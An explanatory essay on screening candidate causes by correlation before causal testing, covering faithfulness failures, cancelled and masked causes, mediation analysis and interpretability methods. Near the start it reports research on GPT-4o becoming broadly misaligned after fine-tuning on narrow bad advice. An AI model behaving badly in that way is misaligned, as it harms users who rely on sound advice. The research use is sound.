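# Screening for strong correlation before looking for causes: what the screen misses

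## The two-step procedure and the ideas it rests on

Researchers looking for the causes of an outcome often have far more candidates than they can test, so many work in two steps. A *correlational screen* ranks the candidates by their statistical association with the outcome and keeps only the strongest. A *causal test* then changes each remaining candidate and measures the effect on the outcome. Geneticists narrow down thousands of genes this way, and AI researchers do the same with the internal parts of neural networks. The weak point is the *miss*, a real cause that the screen drops. Later steps can't recover it because they test only the candidates that the screen kept.

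*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a paper by OpenAI researchers, investigates why the language model GPT-4o starts to behave badly in many areas after further training on bad advice in a single narrow one. From 2.1 million internal features, the researchers kept the 1,000 whose average activity rose most after that training. They then artificially boosted each one and selected the 10 that most strongly controlled the bad behaviour.

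In general form there is a pool of candidates X₁, X₂ and so on, an outcome Y, a score for each candidate's association with Y, and a cutoff. The standard score is the correlation coefficient:

corr(X, Y) = Cov(X, Y) / (σ(X) σ(Y)), with Cov(X, Y) = E[XY] − E[X] E[Y]

Here E stands for an average and σ for a standard deviation. Computed for one candidate with no other variable held fixed, this is the candidate's *marginal correlation*. OpenAI's score, a rise in average activity, is closely related. The difference between two groups' average activity equals, up to a constant factor, the covariance between activity and a two-valued group label. Here the label marks whether the activity came from the model before or after the extra training.

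The cutoff can be a fixed number of top-ranked candidates, a threshold, or somebody's judgement. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) ranked features by how much their activity rose or fell, hand-classified the 200 with the highest and lowest shifts, and picked around 30 per model to test. Human interpretation of what each feature meant was therefore a further screen.

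### What the screen saves and what it loses

People screen first because causal tests take a lot of work. Running two models over one set of prompts gives the average activity of each of the 2.1 million features. A causal test boosts one feature and requires generating and grading a new set of answers each time, so testing OpenAI's whole pool would have taken 2,100 times as many experiments as were run.

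The gap is similar in the study of circuits, the subnetworks that produce a particular behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, compares two methods for finding circuits. ACDC needs a separate forward pass (one run of the network on an input) for every connection it tests. Edge attribution patching scores all the connections using two forward passes and one backward pass, which computes gradients.

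What the procedure finds in the end is a product of two shares:

share of causes found = (share of causes that pass the screen) × (share of those that the test confirms)

Suppose a pool of 10,000 candidates contains 20 real causes. The screen keeps 100 candidates, including 12 of the 20 causes (0.60), and the test confirms 9 of those 12 (0.75). The procedure has therefore found 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.45 of the causes. A flawless test would raise that only to 0.60, because the screen had already removed the other 8 causes.

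The procedure is popular because the screen lets the same number of tests reach many more causes. In this example, a hundred tests on randomly chosen candidates would reach 0.2 causes on average, against 12 with the screen. If the test wrongly passes 5 percent of the 88 survivors that are not causes, the final list holds 9 real causes and about 4 false ones, so roughly two-thirds of it is right, compared with 12 percent before the test. Anyone who checks the list will find it mostly right, but it is missing 11 of the 20 causes. The test wrongly rejected 3 of them, and the screen dropped the other 8. No result on the survivors can reveal those 8, since nobody tested them.

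### Causal graphs, interventions and effects

Explaining why a real cause would score badly requires a way to describe causes separately from correlations. In a *causal graph*, points stand for variables, and an arrow from X to Y means that X is a direct cause of Y. This means that changing X changes Y when the other variables are held fixed, for at least some of their settings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as its example. The knob and the gas connection determine the gas level, the gas level and the igniter determine the flame, and the flame cooks any meat on the grill. Whether a cause is direct depends on which variables the graph includes. If the graph leaves out the gas level, the knob becomes a direct cause of the flame.

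The grill example also shows how observation differs from intervention. An observer can infer something about the knob from a low flame that came about in the usual way, but not from one that someone made with kerosene and a match, even though the meat comes out rare either way. An *intervention* overrides the normal causes of one variable and leaves every other mechanism alone. On the graph, it erases the arrows that point into that variable. A correlational screen uses P(Y | X = x), the distribution of Y among cases where X happened to equal x, while a causal test uses P(Y | do(X = x)), the distribution of Y after someone sets X to x.

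An intervention can reach the outcome by several routes. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, takes the case of a drug that gives patients headaches, for which they take aspirin, which may itself act on the disease. The *total effect* of the drug is what a randomised experiment measures, with patients free to take aspirin as they normally would. The *direct effect* is the part that does not pass through the named intermediate variable, here aspirin, and one measures it by fixing everybody's aspirin at a chosen dose. Write Y(x) for the outcome when someone sets X to x, and Y(x, z) for the outcome when someone also sets the intermediate variable Z to z. For a change in X from x* to x, the average effects are:

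total effect = E[Y(x)] − E[Y(x*)]

direct effect at z = E[Y(x, z)] − E[Y(x*, z)]

The direct effect is the same at every z in a linear system but can vary with z in a nonlinear one. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and for whom the drug works only alongside aspirin. The drug has no effect if aspirin is fixed at zero, its untreated level, but works if aspirin is fixed at a positive dose. Neural networks are nonlinear, so the result of a test that freezes the rest of a network can depend on the frozen values.

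Two assumptions connect the graph with the data. One is the *causal Markov condition*, the assumption that each variable is independent of everything it does not influence, given the values of its direct causes. For instance, if we already know the gas level and the state of the igniter, knowing the position of the knob does not help us predict the flame. It follows that two variables with no causal connection are independent. A correlation that isn't due to chance or a biased sample therefore points to some causal connection, but the candidate and the outcome may share a common cause, or the outcome may cause the candidate. A causal test removes these false positives.

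*Faithfulness* is the converse assumption, that every independence in the data reflects the structure of the graph and not a numerical coincidence. If the dose of a drug turns out to be independent of recovery, faithfulness allows the conclusion that the dose does not affect recovery. The assumption can fail, and Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis (2026), in *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*, write down a small system in which two paths cancel exactly. (Interpretability researchers also call a circuit or an explanation "faithful" when it matches what the network really computes. That is an unrelated use of the word.)

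A screen relies on faithfulness whenever it drops a candidate, because it treats a lack of association as a lack of effect. But faithfulness is not enough, because it implies only that a cause is not exactly independent of its outcome. A screen that keeps the top 1,000 candidates drops a cause ranked 1,001st, however far its score is from zero.

### Zero correlation and independence

Some misses result from the score used, not from a failure of faithfulness. Let X be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let Y = X². Then E[X] = 0 and E[XY] = E[X³] = 0, so the covariance and correlation are both zero. Yet X determines Y completely, and learning that X = 1 raises the probability that Y = 1 from two-thirds to one. The correlation is also zero for any other X with a distribution symmetric around zero, as long as the averages exist.

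Faithfulness holds in this example because the graph has an arrow and the data contain the matching dependence. The correlation coefficient misses this dependence because it measures only straight-line association. A score that responds to dependence of any shape, such as mutual information, detects it. Mutual information measures how many bits of information one variable provides about another on average. It is about 0.92 bits here and would be zero if the variables were independent.

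A better score does not always help. Marx, Gretton and Mooij (2020), in *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions*, discuss two fair coins X and Z and an outcome Y that is 1 when the coins differ and 0 when they match, apart from occasional random errors. Each coin on its own is independent of Y, so no score that tests candidates one at a time can find either. The dependence appears only when the coins are considered together, so this example does violate faithfulness. Even an experiment that sets X and averages over Z finds no effect, although flipping X in any single case, with everything else unchanged, flips Y.

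### The same ideas inside a language model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes long lists of numbers, called *activations*, for each token at each layer. A *sparse autoencoder* rewrites the activations h at one place in the network as a sum of learned directions, h ≈ z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + …, in which only a few of the weights z are nonzero for any given token. A direction together with its weight is called a *latent*. The features in OpenAI's pipeline were latents. Training rewards an autoencoder for accurate reconstruction and sparsity but not for finding latents that influence the model's output, and Barez and colleagues warn that many of the resulting latents may be non-causal.

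A *probe* is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that researchers train to detect a property such as dishonesty from a model's activations. High accuracy shows that the information is present, but later layers may never use it. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend probes as an "efficient first step" that produces hypotheses to test with causal methods.

The causal methods intervene on activations. *Steering* adds a multiple of some direction v to the activations h, giving h + αv. *Ablation* removes a component's contribution, usually by replacing it with zero or an average. *Patching* replaces a component's activations with those it had on another input. *Attribution* estimates the effect of such an intervention without carrying it out. One common version multiplies the difference between the component's activations on two inputs by the gradient of the output, which is exact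 only if the output changes linearly with those activations. Attribution is an approximate causal test, not a correlation, but researchers often use it as a screen, and it too can miss real causes.

Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, treat a network's computation as a causal graph that runs from the input through the components to the output. They measure a component's importance by comparing a normal run with a run on the same input in which they set the component to another value. They call the difference an indirect effect, since it is the part of the input's influence that flows through the component. The same difference is a total effect of the component itself, because everything downstream can respond to the change. In medicine, as Pearl observes, one can seldom test the same person both with and without a treatment. Researchers can run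 a network on the same input as often as they like, so the main obstacle is the number of candidate components.

Developers use *reward models* to train language models. They fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of responses, so that it can score any new response, and then use its scores to train the language model.

### How a real cause can score near zero

A *cancelled cause* acts along opposing paths whose effects sum to about zero, so changing it on its own also shows little. A *masked cause* does change the outcome when changed alone, but another variable offsets it in the data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* gives the hypothetical example of smokers who mostly live in the country, where cleaner air makes up for the harm smoking does to their lungs. Feedback can have a similar result, as when a heater burns more fuel on cold days and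 keeps the room at the same temperature. Some causes act only in combination, like the two coins. Others never vary in the data; a flame needs oxygen, but there is always enough of it around a grill. An effect may also be too small to detect in the sample, a problem common enough that Averin and colleagues consider correct statistical decisions the most fragile assumption in practice.

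## How a cause loses its correlation: cancelling and masking

Birth control pills can cause blood clots in the veins (thrombosis). They also prevent pregnancy, which can itself cause thrombosis. In 1976 the philosopher Germund Hesslow used this case against the theory that a cause always makes its effect more probable. If pregnancy is risky enough, women on the pill may get thrombosis no more often than other women, even though the pill caused some of their clots. The case is now the usual example of a failure of faithfulness and the simplest model of a cancelled cause.

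### Two paths that cancel

Let X be pill use, Z protection from pregnancy and Y freedom from thrombosis, so that high values of Z and Y are good news. Marx and colleagues treat all three as continuous quantities in a linear system. With noise terms e₁ and e₂, which are independent of X and of each other, the system is:

Z = αX + e₁

Y = βZ − γX + e₂

Here α is how well the pill prevents pregnancy, β is how much avoiding pregnancy protects against thrombosis, and γ is the harm that the pill does directly. Writing Var(X) for the variance of X, the covariance follows in two steps:

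Cov(X, Z) = α Var(X)

Cov(X, Y) = β Cov(X, Z) − γ Var(X) = (αβ − γ) Var(X)

When α = 0.8, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.4, the path through pregnancy contributes 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 to the covariance and the direct path subtracts 0.4, so the covariance is zero.

Averin and colleagues substitute one equation into the other in a system of this form, and X drops out. This leaves Y = βe₁ + e₂, which is noise unrelated to X. Pill use and thrombosis are therefore fully independent, so a better measure of association would not help here, although it did when Y was the square of X.

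An experiment that varied only the pill would also show no overall effect. Nothing in the model influences X, so assigning pills at random leaves both equations unchanged, and the total effect of one unit of X is αβ − γ = 0. In a two-step search, the screen would drop the pill, but a causal test that changed only the pill would have rejected it anyway.

Both steps have missed the direct effect. With Z held fixed at any value, Y falls by 0.4 for each unit of X. The harm also appears when Z is free to vary but the other path weakens. For women who cannot become pregnant, α is zero and the total effect of the pill is −0.4. For women who already use another contraceptive, α might be 0.2, and the total effect is then 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.4 = −0.3. If better medical care made pregnancy safer and β fell to 0.2, the total effect in the original population would become 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.24. A researcher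 who had ruled out the pill as a cause would be wrong in all three cases.

Whether the pill causes thrombosis in the balanced population depends on what counts as a cause. Zhang and Spirtes (2008), in *Detection of Unfaithfulness and Robust Causal Inference*, define a total cause as a variable that makes a difference to the outcome when someone intervenes on it alone. The pill is not a total cause in this population, although it is a direct cause relative to these three variables. Their version of the example adds a clotting chemical that the pill puts into the blood. With that chemical in the graph, the pill is not a direct cause either, but two active paths still lead from it to thrombosis. Hitchcock (2003), in *Of Humean Bondage*, considers the pills among other cases and concludes that philosophers should stop looking for "the" causal relation and describe the many ways events can be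 connected. For someone running a screen, the relevant sense of "cause" depends on the purpose of the search. A health service deciding whether to offer the pill to this population needs the total effect, while a researcher who wants to know how clots form, or what would happen in a different population, needs the separate paths.

Effects can also cancel across cases. *When Dependence Disappears*, a paper on systems that change over time, describes a toy ecosystem in which the effect of predator numbers on prey growth has opposite signs in two phases. A simple version is Y = SX + noise, where S is +1 in one phase and −1 in the other and is independent of X. The covariance is then E[S] Var(X), which is zero if the system spends equal time in each phase. With a 60 to 40 split it is 0.2 Var(X), a fifth of its value within the more common phase. An experiment that averages over both phases also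 misses or understates the effect, while one within a single phase finds it in full. According to the paper, this cancellation doesn't require a precise match between the strengths of two paths, but it usually leaves a very weak dependence rather than an exact zero.

### Masked causes

Suppose doctors give an effective drug mainly to their sickest patients. The treated patients may then recover no better than the untreated ones, because the drug only makes up for their worse starting condition. Unlike the pill in the balanced population, this drug has a total effect, and a trial would detect it. The correlation is missing because a third variable, severity of illness, influences both treatment and outcome.

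Let U be severity, X the dose and Y recovery:

X = δU + e₁

Y = bX − cU + e₂

Cov(X, Y) = b Var(X) − cδ Var(U)

The first term comes from the drug's benefit and the second from the tendency of sicker patients to get more of it. They cancel when c = b Var(X) / (δ Var(U)). In a trial, the experimenter sets the dose without regard to severity, which removes the arrow from U to X. Average recovery then rises by b for each additional unit of the drug.

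Yang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical and Causal Robustness for Causal Null Hypothesis Tests*, give a numerical example with a treatment A, a background variable C that the researchers can observe and a common cause U that they cannot:

Y = 2A − 2U + 4C + noise

Raising A by one unit raises Y by 2, yet the correlation between A and Y is zero among cases with the same C. Yang and colleagues calculate this by scaling every variable to a variance of one and adding up the paths. The direct path contributes 2, and the path back from A to U and on to Y contributes 1 × (−2).

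These numbers work only when A and U are perfectly correlated. If both variables have a variance of one, a coefficient of 1 from U to A means that nothing else influences A. Suppose instead that A = U + noise, where U and the noise are each given a variance of one. Then Var(A) = 2 and Cov(A, U) = 1, so the covariance of A and Y at a fixed C is 2 × 2 − 2 × 1 = 2. To mask the effect completely, the term in U has to be −4U, which gives 2 × 2 − 4 × 1 = 0. The effect of A is 2 in both versions.

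In the corrected version, regressing Y on A, U and C recovers the effect if U has been measured. If U is hidden, recovering the effect takes an experiment or another source of variation in A that is unrelated to U. A larger sample only makes the estimate of zero more precise. Yang and colleagues saw this in simulations, with samples of 100 to 1,000 cases, of a test that combines estimates from several causal models, at least one of which must be right. The test's chance of detecting a real effect rose quickly towards one when the wrong models gave nonzero estimates, but was low when offsetting influences made a wrong model's estimate zero.

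Masked causes are the clearest losses in a two-step search, because the causal test would have confirmed them if the screen had let them through. Letting a cancelled cause through the screen helps only if the test also blocks or varies the opposing path.

### Which failures the data can reveal

Zhang and Spirtes ask when a failure of faithfulness can be detected. They assume that the causal Markov condition holds and that researchers have measured every common cause of the variables in the graph. A failure is *detectable* if the observed pattern of independences is not faithful to any causal graph. It is *undetectable* if the pattern is faithful to some graph other than the true one.

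The cancellation in the three-variable version of the pill story cannot be detected from the data. Pill use (X) and thrombosis (Y) are independent overall but correlated among women with the same pregnancy status (Z). In the numerical example, if X and both noise terms have a variance of one, the correlation between X and Y at a fixed Z is about −0.30. Two unrelated causes of a common effect are also independent overall and correlated among cases that share a value of the effect. The data therefore fit the graph pills → pregnancy ← thrombosis, in which the pill has no effect on thrombosis. That graph has two arrows and the true one has three, so choosing the simpler graph gives the wrong answer.

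If the noise is Gaussian, the match is exact and also covers masked causes. With suitable noise variances, the three models below have the same variances and covariances, and so the same data distribution. Coefficients are rounded to two decimals.

| Role of Z | Equations, leaving out noise | Effect on Y of raising X alone by 1 | The same, with Z held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z lies on a path from X to Y (cancelled cause) | Z = 0.8X; Y = 0.5Z − 0.4X | 0 | −0.4 |
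| Z is a common cause of X and Y (masked cause) | X = 0.49Z; Y = 0.5Z − 0.4X | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Z is a common effect of X and Y (X is not a cause of Y) | Z = 0.8X + 0.4Y | 0 | 0 |

No number of observations of X, Y and Z can decide between these models, even though they predict different experimental results. Choosing between them requires knowledge from outside the data. In the pill example, we know that thrombosis neither causes nor prevents pregnancy. In a neural network, the order of the layers provides some of this knowledge, because a later layer cannot influence an earlier one within a single pass.

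Measuring one more variable can expose a cancellation. Zhang and Spirtes suppose that pregnancy raises the risk of thrombosis by slowing blood flow, and add blood flow to the graph. The links form a chain from pills to pregnancy to blood flow to thrombosis, and the pill's direct effect exactly cancels the chain's. Because pills and thrombosis are independent, a faithful graph would need a common effect along the chain. Pregnancy cannot be a common effect of pills and blood flow, because those two are correlated, and blood flow cannot be a common effect of pregnancy and thrombosis for the same reason. No faithful graph fits, so we can tell from the data that something is wrong, but not which arrow is missing.

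The violation of faithfulness in the two-coin example can also be detected, because no graph fits all the observed relationships. A graph without arrows would make the coins and the outcome jointly independent, but they are not. Under faithfulness, a graph with any arrow would make at least one pair of them dependent, but every pair is independent.

Some detectable failures involve no missed cause. Zhang and Spirtes borrow a story in which a dog bites the right hand of a terrorist who is about to set off a bomb, so the terrorist presses the button with the left hand. The bite influences which hand presses the button, and pressing the button causes the explosion, but the bite makes no difference to whether the bomb goes off, so it is correct to exclude it when searching for causes of the explosion.

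Their main theorem covers all these cases. It assumes the Markov condition and *minimality*, which means that deleting any arrow from the true graph would violate the Markov condition. An undetectable failure then requires a triangle (three variables with an arrow between each pair) in which two of the variables are independent, either outright or given certain others, because at least two connections offset each other. Undetectable failures are therefore less of a worry in sparse graphs, which have few triangles. *How long must an honest confidence interval be after causal discovery?* (2026) applies the theorem to rival explanations of a data set that rely on cancellation. It shows that even after all arrows with a coefficient of zero are deleted, such an explanation contains a triangle in which an arrow has a nonzero coefficient but the two variables it joins have zero correlation when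 suitable other variables are held fixed.

A correlational screen benefits little from any of this, because it computes one number per candidate and never compares that number with anything else. Detecting a failure requires testing for independence again with other variables held fixed, and even methods designed to infer causal graphs can do too little of this. PC, a widely used algorithm of this type, goes wrong when the pill story includes the clotting chemical. After finding that pills and thrombosis are independent, it stops testing that pair and infers that pregnancy is their common effect. Zhang and Spirtes describe a more careful variant, Conservative PC, that keeps testing. It finds that pills and thrombosis are also independent when pregnancy and the chemical are both held fixed, which could not happen if pregnancy were a common effect, so it leaves the direction of the arrows undecided.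 In simulations it ran almost as fast as PC and was significantly more reliable on samples of moderate size, even when faithfulness held. The extra tests evidently also guard against errors from dependences too weak for the sample to show.

### A screen built into a research method

Psychologists made a correlational screen part of their standard procedure for *mediation analysis*, which tests whether X affects Y through an intermediate variable M. Reuben Baron and David Kenny set out the procedure in 1986. *The Mediating Role of Early Maladaptive Schemas*, a study of depression in young adults, describes its steps. The researcher first shows that X has a significant overall effect on Y, then that X affects M, and then that M affects Y in a regression that also includes X. Finally, the researcher checks how much of X's effect remains in that regression. If X has no significant overall effect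 on Y, the analysis ends at the first step.

The depression study added its own screen. It examined whether co-rumination, the habit of going over problems again and again with a friend, leads to depression through lasting negative beliefs about oneself and others. It measured five groups of such beliefs. It treated a correlation as important only if it was at least 0.30 in size, which corresponds to 9 percent of the variance, and tested for mediation only in the groups whose correlations with co-rumination were at least that large.

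In a linear model, write a for the effect of X on M, b for the effect of M on Y with X held fixed, c′ for the direct effect and c for the total effect. Then:

c = ab + c′

David MacKinnon, Jennifer Krull and Chondra Lockwood described *inconsistent mediation* in 2000, in which the indirect effect ab and the direct effect c′ have opposite signs. The total effect c can then be close to zero even when both paths are strong. In the pill example, ab is 0.4, c′ is −0.4 and c is 0, so a researcher following Baron and Kenny's first step would stop before examining pregnancy. Xinshu Zhao, John Lynch and Qimei Chen argued in 2010 that researchers should drop this step and require only that ab differ from zero.

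The first step can also fail when no effects cancel. Suppose X has a correlation of 0.3 with M, M has a correlation of 0.3 with Y, and X has no direct effect on Y. The correlation between X and Y is then 0.09. At the usual 5 percent significance level, a researcher needs fewer than 100 people for an 80 percent chance of detecting either link, but about 970 for the same chance of detecting the correlation between X and Y. A study of 200 people would probably detect both links but miss that correlation, and so fail the first step.

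Researchers have been moving away from the rule. *Number of children and maternal mental health*, a study of mothers in China, found no significant association between the two among employed mothers. The paper notes that researchers traditionally saw no need for a mediation analysis in that situation, but it includes one. The analysis found an indirect effect on anxiety through family conflict of 0.045 (95 percent confidence interval 0.020 to 0.072) and a similar one on depression.

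Still, the rule has some merit. Baron and Kenny wrote for researchers who wanted to explain an effect they had already found, and without an effect there is nothing for them to explain. The total effect is also what matters to anyone who can change only X. The rule gives some protection against false discoveries too. Researchers usually observe M without setting it, and a regression on observed values of M can produce opposing paths that don't exist.

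*CRP and SAA1 Haplotypes*, a genetics study, shows how this could happen. It examines variants of the gene SAA1 and blood levels of two proteins, serum amyloid A (SAA) and C-reactive protein (CRP). In four analyses, the total effects of the variants on CRP were −0.002, −0.006, −0.006 and 0.054, none of them significant. Yet the variants were clearly associated with SAA levels, which were positively associated with CRP levels, and tests of the indirect path through SAA gave z-scores between 6 and 9, far beyond what chance would produce. The direct effects were about as large as the indirect ones and had the opposite sign. *CRP and SAA1 Haplotypes* interprets this as suppression, in which the direct and indirect effects mask each other.

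That may be right, but the near-perfect balance is weak evidence for it. Since c = ab + c′, the direct effect c′ has to be close to −ab whenever the total effect c is close to zero, whatever the reason. A simpler possible explanation is that SAA1 affects SAA, inflammation raises both SAA and CRP, and SAA1 has no influence on CRP. SAA would then be a common effect of the gene and inflammation. Among people with the same SAA level, those whose variant produces less of it would tend to have more inflammation and therefore more CRP, and this would appear in the regression as a direct effect of the gene. This is the same ambiguity as in the three-variable pill story, and a larger sample would not remove it. To find out whether two real paths cancel, someone would have to change SAA levels directly and see whether CRP changes.

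## How often causes go uncorrelated

In the pill example, harm and benefit cancel only if αβ equals γ exactly. The usual defence of faithfulness is that such exact matches essentially never happen. Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines made this argument for linear models with Gaussian noise, and Christopher Meek extended it to discrete variables in 1995.

Every choice of α, β and γ is a point in three-dimensional space, and the choices with αβ = γ form a surface, which has no volume. If the coefficients come from a smooth probability distribution over the space, the chance that they land on the surface is therefore zero. Weinberger (2017), in *Faithfulness, Coordination and Causal Coincidences*, compares this to hitting one particular line on a board with an infinitely thin dart. The argument extends to graphs of any size. In a linear model, a correlation (with or without other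 variables held fixed) is zero only when a certain polynomial in the coefficients is zero. Unless the graph makes that polynomial zero everywhere, its solutions have no volume. A finite graph has only finitely many such polynomials, so their combined solutions have no volume either.

The philosopher Daniel Steel showed in 2006 that this conclusion holds only if each coefficient varies continuously even when the others are known. That condition can fail if somebody chooses γ after looking at α and β.

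The argument also applies only to correlations of exactly zero. Even a thin layer around the surface has volume, though the surface itself has none, and coefficients in that layer produce correlations close to zero. A screen for strong correlation misses these causes too, because their effects nearly cancel.

### How small is too small?

A correlation measured in a sample differs from the true one by chance. If r is the true correlation and n the number of independent cases, the inverse hyperbolic tangent of the measured correlation is roughly normal, with mean atanh r and standard deviation 1/√(n − 3). The number of cases needed to detect r is then:

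n ≈ ((z_α + z_β) / atanh r)² + 3

Here z_α is the significance cutoff in standard deviations, 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, and z_β is 0.84 for an 80 percent chance of detection. For r = 0.05, a single test requires:

n ≈ ((1.96 + 0.84) / 0.0500)² + 3 ≈ 3,140

With 10,000 candidates, a 5 percent level would let through about 500 that have no association with the outcome at all. The simplest correction divides 5 percent by 10,000, which raises z_α to 4.56:

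n ≈ ((4.56 + 0.84) / 0.0500)² + 3 ≈ 11,700

Correcting for 10,000 times as many tests multiplies the required sample by less than four. The size of the correlation matters much more, because halving it roughly quadruples the required sample. When a cause's effects nearly cancel, the sample needed to detect it can quickly become too large to collect.

Chance has a similar influence on a screen that keeps a fixed number of candidates, even though such a screen has no significance level. Suppose that almost all of the 10,000 candidates are unrelated to the outcome, the sample has 1,000 cases and the screen keeps 100 candidates. Chance alone gives about 100 unrelated candidates a measured correlation above 0.08 in either direction, so the cutoff is roughly 0.08. A cause with a true correlation of 0.05 passes only about 16 percent of the time. With 12,000 cases, the cutoff falls to about 0.024,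 and the same cause almost always passes.

More data reduces sampling error, but it can't lift a cause above other candidates whose true correlations with the outcome are stronger. If 100 candidates share a common cause with the outcome and each has a true correlation of 0.1 with the outcome, a cause with a true correlation of 0.05 ranks below all of them even in an infinite sample. The formula does not account for this problem.

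### Near-violations in random graphs

Zhang and Spirtes proposed the strong faithfulness assumption, which rules out correlations that are nearly zero, in *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* (2012, first presented in 2003). For a number λ between 0 and 1, a Gaussian distribution is *λ-strong-faithful* to a graph if every correlation that the graph does not force to be zero is larger than λ in absolute value. This includes partial correlations, which are correlations between two variables with other variables held fixed.

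Ordinary faithfulness gives no guarantee at any particular sample size, which is why the stricter assumption is used. With enough data, an algorithm such as PC finds the right graph for any faithful distribution, up to graphs that the data cannot separate. But some faithful distributions are arbitrarily close to unfaithful ones, so no single sample size is enough for all of them. If every relevant correlation must exceed λ, a single sample size can be enough for all the distributions that meet this condition.

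The drawback is that the excluded cases now make up a nonzero share of the possible coefficient choices. In *Geometry of the Faithfulness Assumption in Causal Inference*, Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013) considered linear models in which every noise term has a variance of one and every arrow's coefficient is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. For three kinds of graph with p variables, they proved lower bounds on the share of coefficient choices that violate λ-strong-faithfulness. The last column gives each bound for ten variables and λ = 0.01.

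| Graph | Lower bound on the share of violations | p = 10, λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Tree, with one path between any two variables | 1 − (1 − λ)^(p − 1) | 8.6% |
| Single loop, ignoring the direction of the arrows | 1 − (1 − λ)^(p + (p − 1)(p − 2)/2) | 37% |
| Two end variables joined through p − 2 separate intermediates | 1 − (1 − λ)^((p − 2)(2^(p − 3) + 1)) | over 99.99% |

In a tree, only one path connects any two variables, so nothing can cancel. A correlation is small only if some coefficient on the path is small, or if the path is long and its coefficients have a small product. Loops make cancellation possible, and the number of possible cancellations grows quickly with the number of loops.

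Uhler and colleagues also simulated random graphs, 10,000 for each setting. With ten variables and an average of two neighbours per variable, about 90 percent of the models violated the assumption at λ = 0.01 and about 70 percent at λ = 0.001. The share rose with the number of variables and the density of arrows.

Even strong causes, which a researcher would not want to miss, can have near-zero correlations with their effects when there are enough routes between the variables. Repeating the simulations with coefficients of at least 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 in absolute value greatly reduced the violations in trees and reduced them less in single loops, but made hardly any difference in the graphs with many parallel paths.

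The uniform distribution is an assumption. All the cancelling surfaces pass through the point where every coefficient is zero, so a distribution concentrated near zero would produce more violations, and one concentrated near −1 and 1 would produce fewer. Nobody knows which better describes the systems people screen.

### What these numbers mean for a screen

The 90 percent figure is the share of models in which at least one relevant correlation falls below λ, for any pair of variables and with any set of the others held fixed. It is not the share of causes that a screen loses. A screen for the causes of one outcome among ten variables computes nine correlations, but the ten variables form 45 pairs, each with 256 possible sets of other variables, which makes 11,520 correlations in all.

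The three-variable model in the same paper allows an exact comparison. It has the same shape as the pill example:

X₂ = a₁₂X₁ + e₂

X₃ = a₁₃X₁ + a₂₃X₂ + e₃

corr(X₁, X₃) = c / √(c² + a₂₃² + 1), with c = a₁₃ + a₁₂a₂₃

Of the six correlations that could come close to zero here, a screen for the causes of X₃ would score X₁ only on the one between X₁ and X₃. With coefficients drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, this correlation is below 0.05 in absolute value in about 5.7 percent of cases. Without the path through X₂, the figure would be 5.0 percent, so most of the near-zero correlations come from weak direct effects. When the direct coefficient a₁₃ is at least 0.5 in absolute value, only about 2 percent of cases fall below 0.05, all because the path through X₂ nearly cancels the direct effect.

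Even when many parallel paths connect a cause to its effect, the correlation between them is rarely close to zero. In the graph with two end variables and eight intermediates, a near-violation somewhere is almost certain, but the correlation between the two ends is below 0.05 in only about 8 percent of random draws, because eight random contributions rarely sum to almost zero.

These figures depend on the cutoff. A screen that keeps a small fraction of a large pool may have an effective cutoff of 0.3. At that cutoff, it misses X₁ in more than a third of the three-variable cases, mostly because X₁'s total effect is modest compared with the other influences on X₃. If coefficients are random and independent, cancellation hides few causes, and a strict cutoff excludes many more.

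X₁ is also easier to find when the order of the variables is known. Uhler and colleagues point out that each arrow in the model then corresponds to a coefficient in an ordinary regression, and faithfulness no longer matters. In the three-variable model, one would regress X₃ on X₁ and X₂ together. Screening by marginal correlation ignores the order, so it can still miss causes like X₁, a problem that using the order would partly avoid.

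How often the screen misses causes also depends on what counts as a miss. In 2024 the blogger niplav posted a simulation on the discussion site LessWrong, using random linear models of 4 to 16 variables. The simulation counted a cause as missed when its correlation with its effect was weaker than the strongest correlation between two variables of which neither causes the other.

This is a poor measure of "no correlation". Two variables with a strong common cause might have a correlation of 0.8, and a cause with a correlation of 0.5 would then count as missed, even though it could easily be detected in a sample of 30. The bar also tends to rise with the number of variables in the model, because four variables form 6 pairs and 16 form 120, and the largest correlation among more pairs is usually higher. More causes can therefore count as missed even if causes are as strongly correlated with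 their effects as before.

This measure is closer to what a top-k ranking drops, because a ranking does compare causes with non-causes. It is still too strict for most screens, since a screen that keeps 1,000 candidates can rank hundreds of non-causes above a real cause and still keep that cause. The strongest non-causal pair also may not include the outcome of interest, whereas a screen compares only candidates for the same outcome. The measure is too lenient in one respect, because it ignores causes pushed off the list by more strongly correlated causes. A simulation of screening would fix one outcome and a list length k, then report the share of real causes outside the top k.

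### Discovery methods under graded violations

The bounds above concern models and leave open how much a near-violation harms the methods people use. In *TCD-Arena*, Stein, Penzel and colleagues (2026) built a testing kit for algorithms that infer causes from time series. They ran ten methods about 30 million times in total on simulated data with 33 kinds of violated assumption, each at five levels of severity.

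Three of the 33 concern faithfulness. In two of them, a variable Xⱼ affects Xᵢ both directly and through Xₖ, either within the same time step or with delays. Leaving out the time indices, the equations are:

Xₖ = 2vXⱼ + noise

Xᵢ = (−v + d)Xⱼ + 0.5Xₖ + noise

The number v is drawn at random between 0.3 and 0.5. The path through Xₖ contributes 0.5 × 2v = v, so the total effect of Xⱼ on Xᵢ is d, which falls from 0.2 to 0 in steps of 0.05. The third violation shrinks the coefficients without any cancellation. They range from 0.12 to 0.24 at the mildest level and from 0.03 to 0.05 at the most severe.

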